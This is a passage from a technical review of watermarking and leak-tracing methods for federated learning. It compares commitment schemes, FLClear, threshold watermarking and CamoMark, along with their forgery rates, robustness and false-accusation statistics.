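A leaker can also claim to have owned the model all along. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning*, call this an ambiguity attack. In its simplest form, the leaker feeds 100 noise images to the stolen model, records its answers, and presents the images and answers as a secret trigger set. The model will match all 100 answers, which may be a better result than the real owners can show.

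A commitment made before the model's release answers most such claims. The group combines its triggers, their answers and a long random number into one file, and publishes the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. The hash reveals nothing about the triggers, and nobody can find a different file with the same hash. In a dispute, the group shows the file to the judge, who recalculates the hash and checks its publication date. Someone who made up triggers after getting hold of the model can't produce a commitment from before the release.

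In federated learning, the group has to commit to its triggers even earlier. Participants have useful versions of the model long before its release, so a dishonest participant could invent triggers from an early version and commit to them the same week as the group. Committing before training starts prevents this, because no model exists yet to derive triggers from.

The group should commit to each participant's marks separately, in a single numbered list. Without these commitments, the server could look at a suspect model's answers and then claim it had assigned them to hospital 3. The single list matters because a server that could publish unlimited commitments might prepare thousands and later open only the convenient one. With BlackCATT, the server can commit to the assigned answers at the start but has to publish a new code each round for the changing trigger images. Each code is only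 a few dozen bytes long. However, commitments don't prevent a server from leaking a participant's real copy.

Yang and colleagues make forgery harder by restricting what counts as a trigger set. They divide each image into patches and put noise in one of them. A secret key determines which patch goes with which answer, and so determines the whole trigger set. A forger would need to find a key whose triggers the model happens to answer correctly, which is much harder than collecting arbitrary noise images.

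### Tracing and secure aggregation

As published, TraMark can't work with secure aggregation, because in each round the server needs to see each participant's own update to change that participant's reserved parameters. Suppose two participants change a reserved parameter by +0.03 and −0.01. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total, +0.02, so it can't determine in whose copy to raise the parameter and in whose to lower it.

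Participants could send the reserved parameters separately and unprotected, but this would reveal where the marks are. The server might do better to ignore participants' changes to these parameters and keep its existing values. It would then need only the total for the other 99% of the model. The reserved parameters usually matter least, so accuracy might fall only slightly, but this would need testing.

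BlackCATT looks easier to combine with secure aggregation. The server collects every participant's trained copy but uses them only to calculate the average change. It adds this average to each marked copy it has stored, then trains those copies on the triggers. Participants could instead calculate their own changes and submit them through secure aggregation, which would give the server the same average. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues neither propose nor test this combination. It would protect the participants' data but not prevent framing, because the server would still have every marked copy.

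FedTracker avoids the conflict because its server needs only the combined update, but the investigator can't name anyone without the suspect model's parameters.

### Marks that participants add themselves

Participants who don't trust the server can mark the model themselves during local training. Yang and colleagues describe a company that trains a model together with its customers and hires a third party to run the server. Homomorphic encryption hides the model from the server, so the server can't mark it. Instead, the company trains its own copy on secret triggers and strengthens its updates so that averaging them with everyone else's doesn't erase the mark. The mark proves that the company owns the model, but it can't show whose copy was leaked because it is the same in every copy.

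Gu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *FLClear*, let every participant add a mark, so that a server can't erase their contributions or claim the model for itself. Each participant's mark is a recognisable picture, such as a hospital's logo, which the verifier recovers by running the network backwards. A layer that multiplies its input $x$ by weights $W$ and adds offsets $b$ computes

$$y = xW^{\mathsf T} + b, \qquad\text{and its reverse computes}\qquad x' = (y-b)\,W .$$

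The reverse layer has the same weights as the original layer, and Gu and colleagues define similar reversals for the other kinds of layer. A network that turns a photograph into ten scores can therefore be run backwards to turn ten numbers into a picture.

Each participant chooses ten secret numbers as its key. It trains the weights to classify photographs when the network runs forwards and, at the same time, to turn the key into the logo when the network runs backwards. The participant also trains with slightly altered keys, so that those very close to the real key still produce the logo and those further away do not. Without this extra training, many different keys would produce something like the logo, and a forger could easily find one.

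The tests had 10 to 50 participants and used small images. The marks had little effect on accuracy. Gu and colleagues scored how closely each recovered logo resembled the original, with 1 meaning identical, and most scores were above 0.9. The logos survived the removal of about 60% of the parameters but deteriorated sharply when 80% were removed.

Gu and colleagues tested forgery by assuming an attacker who has the model, knows what a participant's logo looks like, and searches for a key that produces it. They made 300 attempts for each dataset. The table shows the share that succeeded with one of their settings, depending on how closely the picture the key produces must match the logo for the verifier to accept it.

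| Required similarity | MNIST (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33.7 | 100 | 17.7 | 78.3 |
| 0.3 | 25.0 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 22.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 16.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gu and colleagues report a forgery rate of 0%, but on MNIST this holds only at the strictest threshold, which some genuine marks would also fail. With 50 participants, the logos used as marks scored 0.88 on CIFAR-100. A genuine logo scored only 0.61 after someone removed 40% of a Fashion-MNIST model's parameters. A group would therefore have to choose between rejecting some true claims and accepting some false ones.

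The verifier also needs certain statistics that each participant saves during training, because some layers can't run backwards without them. Gu and colleagues regard these statistics as an extra secret that a forger lacks. But a forger could invent them along with the key, and would then have many more numbers to adjust. The forgery tests did not cover this, because they let the attacker adjust only the key. Participants should therefore commit to their key, logo and statistics before the release.

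FLClear can settle who contributed to a model, but it can't identify a leaker, because every copy contains all the participants' logos.

### A mark that members can check only together

A watermark that every participant knows is easy to remove, and separate watermarks from many participants weaken one another. *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, 2026) avoids both problems with a single watermark whose key no participant has. Any $t$ of the $K$ participants can check a suspect model together, but a smaller group can neither check it nor reconstruct the key. Five hospitals, for example, might set $t$ to three.

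The key, $\tau$, is a long list of random numbers. A trusted dealer splits it using Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method from 1979. Suppose one of the numbers is 7 and any two of three hospitals should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a random line that has the value 7 at $x = 0$, such as $7 + 3x$, and gives each hospital one point on it. The values at $x$ = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. A hospital that knows only one point can't work out the value at $x = 0$, but any two hospitals can, because two points determine the line. To require three hospitals to cooperate, the dealer uses a parabola instead. If the group has no dealer it trusts, the participants can generate the shares among themselves.

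The hospitals can put the number into the model without ever reconstructing it. For the points 1, 2 and 3, the publicly known multipliers are 3, −3 and 1, and

$$3\cdot 10 - 3\cdot 13 + 1\cdot 16 = 7 .$$

In every round, the hospitals scale the numbers 30, −39 and 16 by the same small factor $s$, and each adds its result to the relevant parameter of its own trained model. Secure aggregation hides the individual models from the server. The three numbers sum to 7, so averaging moves the whole model in the direction of the key, by $(s/K)\,\tau$ per round. The participants adjust $s$ to the size of their recent updates so that the mark neither disappears nor disrupts training.

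To check a suspect model with parameters $\theta$, the group measures how closely they align with the key. This requires the sum of the products of matching entries, $\theta\cdot\tau$. Each participant $i$ in the checking group $G$ calculates this sum for its own share $s_i$ and submits a single number, and the group combines them using the multipliers $\lambda_i$:

$$\theta\cdot\tau = \sum_{i\in G} \lambda_i\,(\theta\cdot s_i), \qquad z = \frac{\cos(\theta,\tau)-\mu}{\sigma} .$$

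The cosine is $\theta\cdot\tau$ divided by the lengths of the two lists. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Its average and spread for unmarked models are $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so $z$ measures how unusual the result is. Bakr and colleagues accept a model as the group's if $z$ is at least 4, which about three in 100,000 unrelated models should reach. On CIFAR-10, a cosine of only about 0.04 meets this threshold.

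This error rate is better supported than BlackCATT's. Nobody adjusts the key to suit the model, so a model trained without the mark should align with it only by chance. Bakr and colleagues compared five unmarked models per dataset with 2,000 random keys each and found that these chance alignments fit the usual bell curve well. An investigator who checks 1,000 unrelated models would still have about a 3% chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 6 would cut the rate to about one in a billion per model, but an attacker could then escape detection by removing less of the mark.

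In the tests, 4 to 128 participants trained an image network, and the shared mark remained detectable with all 128. When each participant used a separate mark, the marks fell below the threshold once 16 or more took part. At the recommended strength, accuracy fell by at most about 0.3 percentage points. At four times that strength, losses were 1.2 to 2.5 points in the paper's table, but the largest loss is given as 4.6 in the text.

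The mark survived the removal of up to 90% of the parameters, rounding of parameters to 4 bits, and 100 passes of further training on up to a fifth of the data. Bakr and colleagues also tested an attack in which a participant uses saved versions of the model to estimate the mark's direction and then trains against it. This attack worked better than ordinary fine-tuning but made the model much less accurate before the mark disappeared.

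Only distillation reliably removed the mark, because the new network's parameters have no particular relation to the key. Bakr and colleagues found that distillation produced a useful model only with at least 20% of the training data. They regard this requirement as a substantial obstacle, but in a group of five hospitals of similar size, each member already has that much.

The method also requires the suspect model's parameters and assumes that participants follow the protocol. A leaker in the checking group could submit a false number to spoil the result, so the other members should repeat the check without that participant. The dealer can publish a commitment to the key at the start, but the group can check the key against this commitment only by reconstructing the key, which ends the key's secrecy.

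A positive result proves only that a model came from the group, because all participants receive the same mark. To find the leaker, the group would also need a mark that identifies the individual participant, and someone would have to test whether the two marks interfere with each other.

### Servers that filter out participants' marks

A dishonest server can remove participants' marks while appearing to protect the model. It can use robust aggregation, a family of averaging methods that defend against poisoning by limiting the influence of unusual updates, often by discarding them. An update from a participant that trains on marked data can also look unusual, so these methods can suppress the mark.

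Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) first reported this for language models in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*. To prove that a finished model learned from their text, participants have a language model write that text using a secret key that makes some words slightly more likely than others. A model trained on the text picks up this preference, which the participants can test for. The test gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a preference at least as strong in a model that never learned from the text.

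Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, reported a larger study in which 30 participants trained models with 410 million to one billion parameters. Two of the participants used marked text. With ordinary averaging, three of the four marking methods worked, and the best p-value was about $10^{-59}$. When the server switched to RandEigen, a recent method of strong robust aggregation, all the marks became undetectable, and the p-value in the best case rose to 0.39. Two older robust methods weakened the marks without erasing them.

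Filtering barely harms the model. In the 2025 experiments, RandEigen increased the model's error by at most 0.34%. In one experiment, only 3.5% of the updates from marking participants passed the filter, although about half of the discarded updates came from participants without marks. The server's operator could therefore defend the filtering as a routine precaution.

The proposed remedy, CamoMark, disguises the marked updates. The participant keeps the marked words but slightly changes the embedding vectors that represent them during training. It looks for vectors $E$ that minimise

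$$\lVert g(E) - g_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big(1-\cos(E, E_0)\big),$$

where $g(E)$ is the update that the marked text would produce, $g_{\text{ref}}$ is a typical update from unmarked text, and $E_0$ are the original vectors. The first term makes the update look ordinary, and the second keeps the vectors close to the real words so that the model still learns the mark. The participant can't see the others' updates, so it estimates a typical one by training a second model on its own unmarked text.

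CamoMark's marks survived RandEigen in all six combinations of model and text, with p-values between 0.004 and 0.046. The results improved when participants pooled their keys, though not always. When four of the 30 participants marked and tested together, the best p-value was about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, but one model gave a p-value of 0.10 with three marking participants, which counts as a failure.

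Huang and colleagues count any p-value below 0.05 as a success, which is far too lenient for an accusation. If 30 participants each test their own key on one unrelated model, there is a 79% chance that at least one gets a false alarm. Bakr and colleagues' threshold is about 1,500 times stricter. Huang and colleagues themselves list false attribution as a risk and describe p-values as statistical evidence rather than proof.

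Filtering threatens only marks that participants add, such as FLClear's logos, because a server that adds traceable marks does so after combining the updates. Secure aggregation would stop a dishonest server from filtering, because the server couldn't compare individual updates, but it would also stop an honest server from filtering out poisoned updates. CamoMark raises a similar difficulty because a poisoner could disguise harmful updates in much the same way.

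### What an independent trial would need

So far, each method's inventors have run the tests, chosen the unrelated models and assumed an honest server. An independent trial would start with a consortium training a realistic model while its server adds traceable marks. Before training, the server would commit to every participant's marks, the accusation rule and the threshold, so nobody could change them after seeing the results.

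The organisers would then give the investigators a mixture of suspect models without saying where each came from. Some would be leaked copies, altered or merged in various ways. Most would not be leaked copies, and these should include models that members had trained alone on their own data and models that outsiders had built from the same public original. The investigators would have to be allowed to accuse nobody.

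The more innocent models the trial includes, the lower the false accusation rate it can establish. If the investigators make no false accusations in 300 of them, the true rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 models, which is feasible if most are inexpensive adaptations of public ones. Claims of a one-in-a-million rate will always depend partly on theory, so the trial should also check the theory's assumptions, in particular by recording whether the same participants are repeatedly accused falsely. A court that asks how often the method errs would need these figures for each type of suspect model, because the average error rate could be low even if the rate for members' own models is high.

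In some test cases, the organisers should have the server's staff leak a participant's copy of the model, and let both sides present their logs and commitments to a panel that doesn't know who leaked it. If the panel can't tell these leaks from real leaks by participants, an accusation should name both the participant and the server's operator as suspects.
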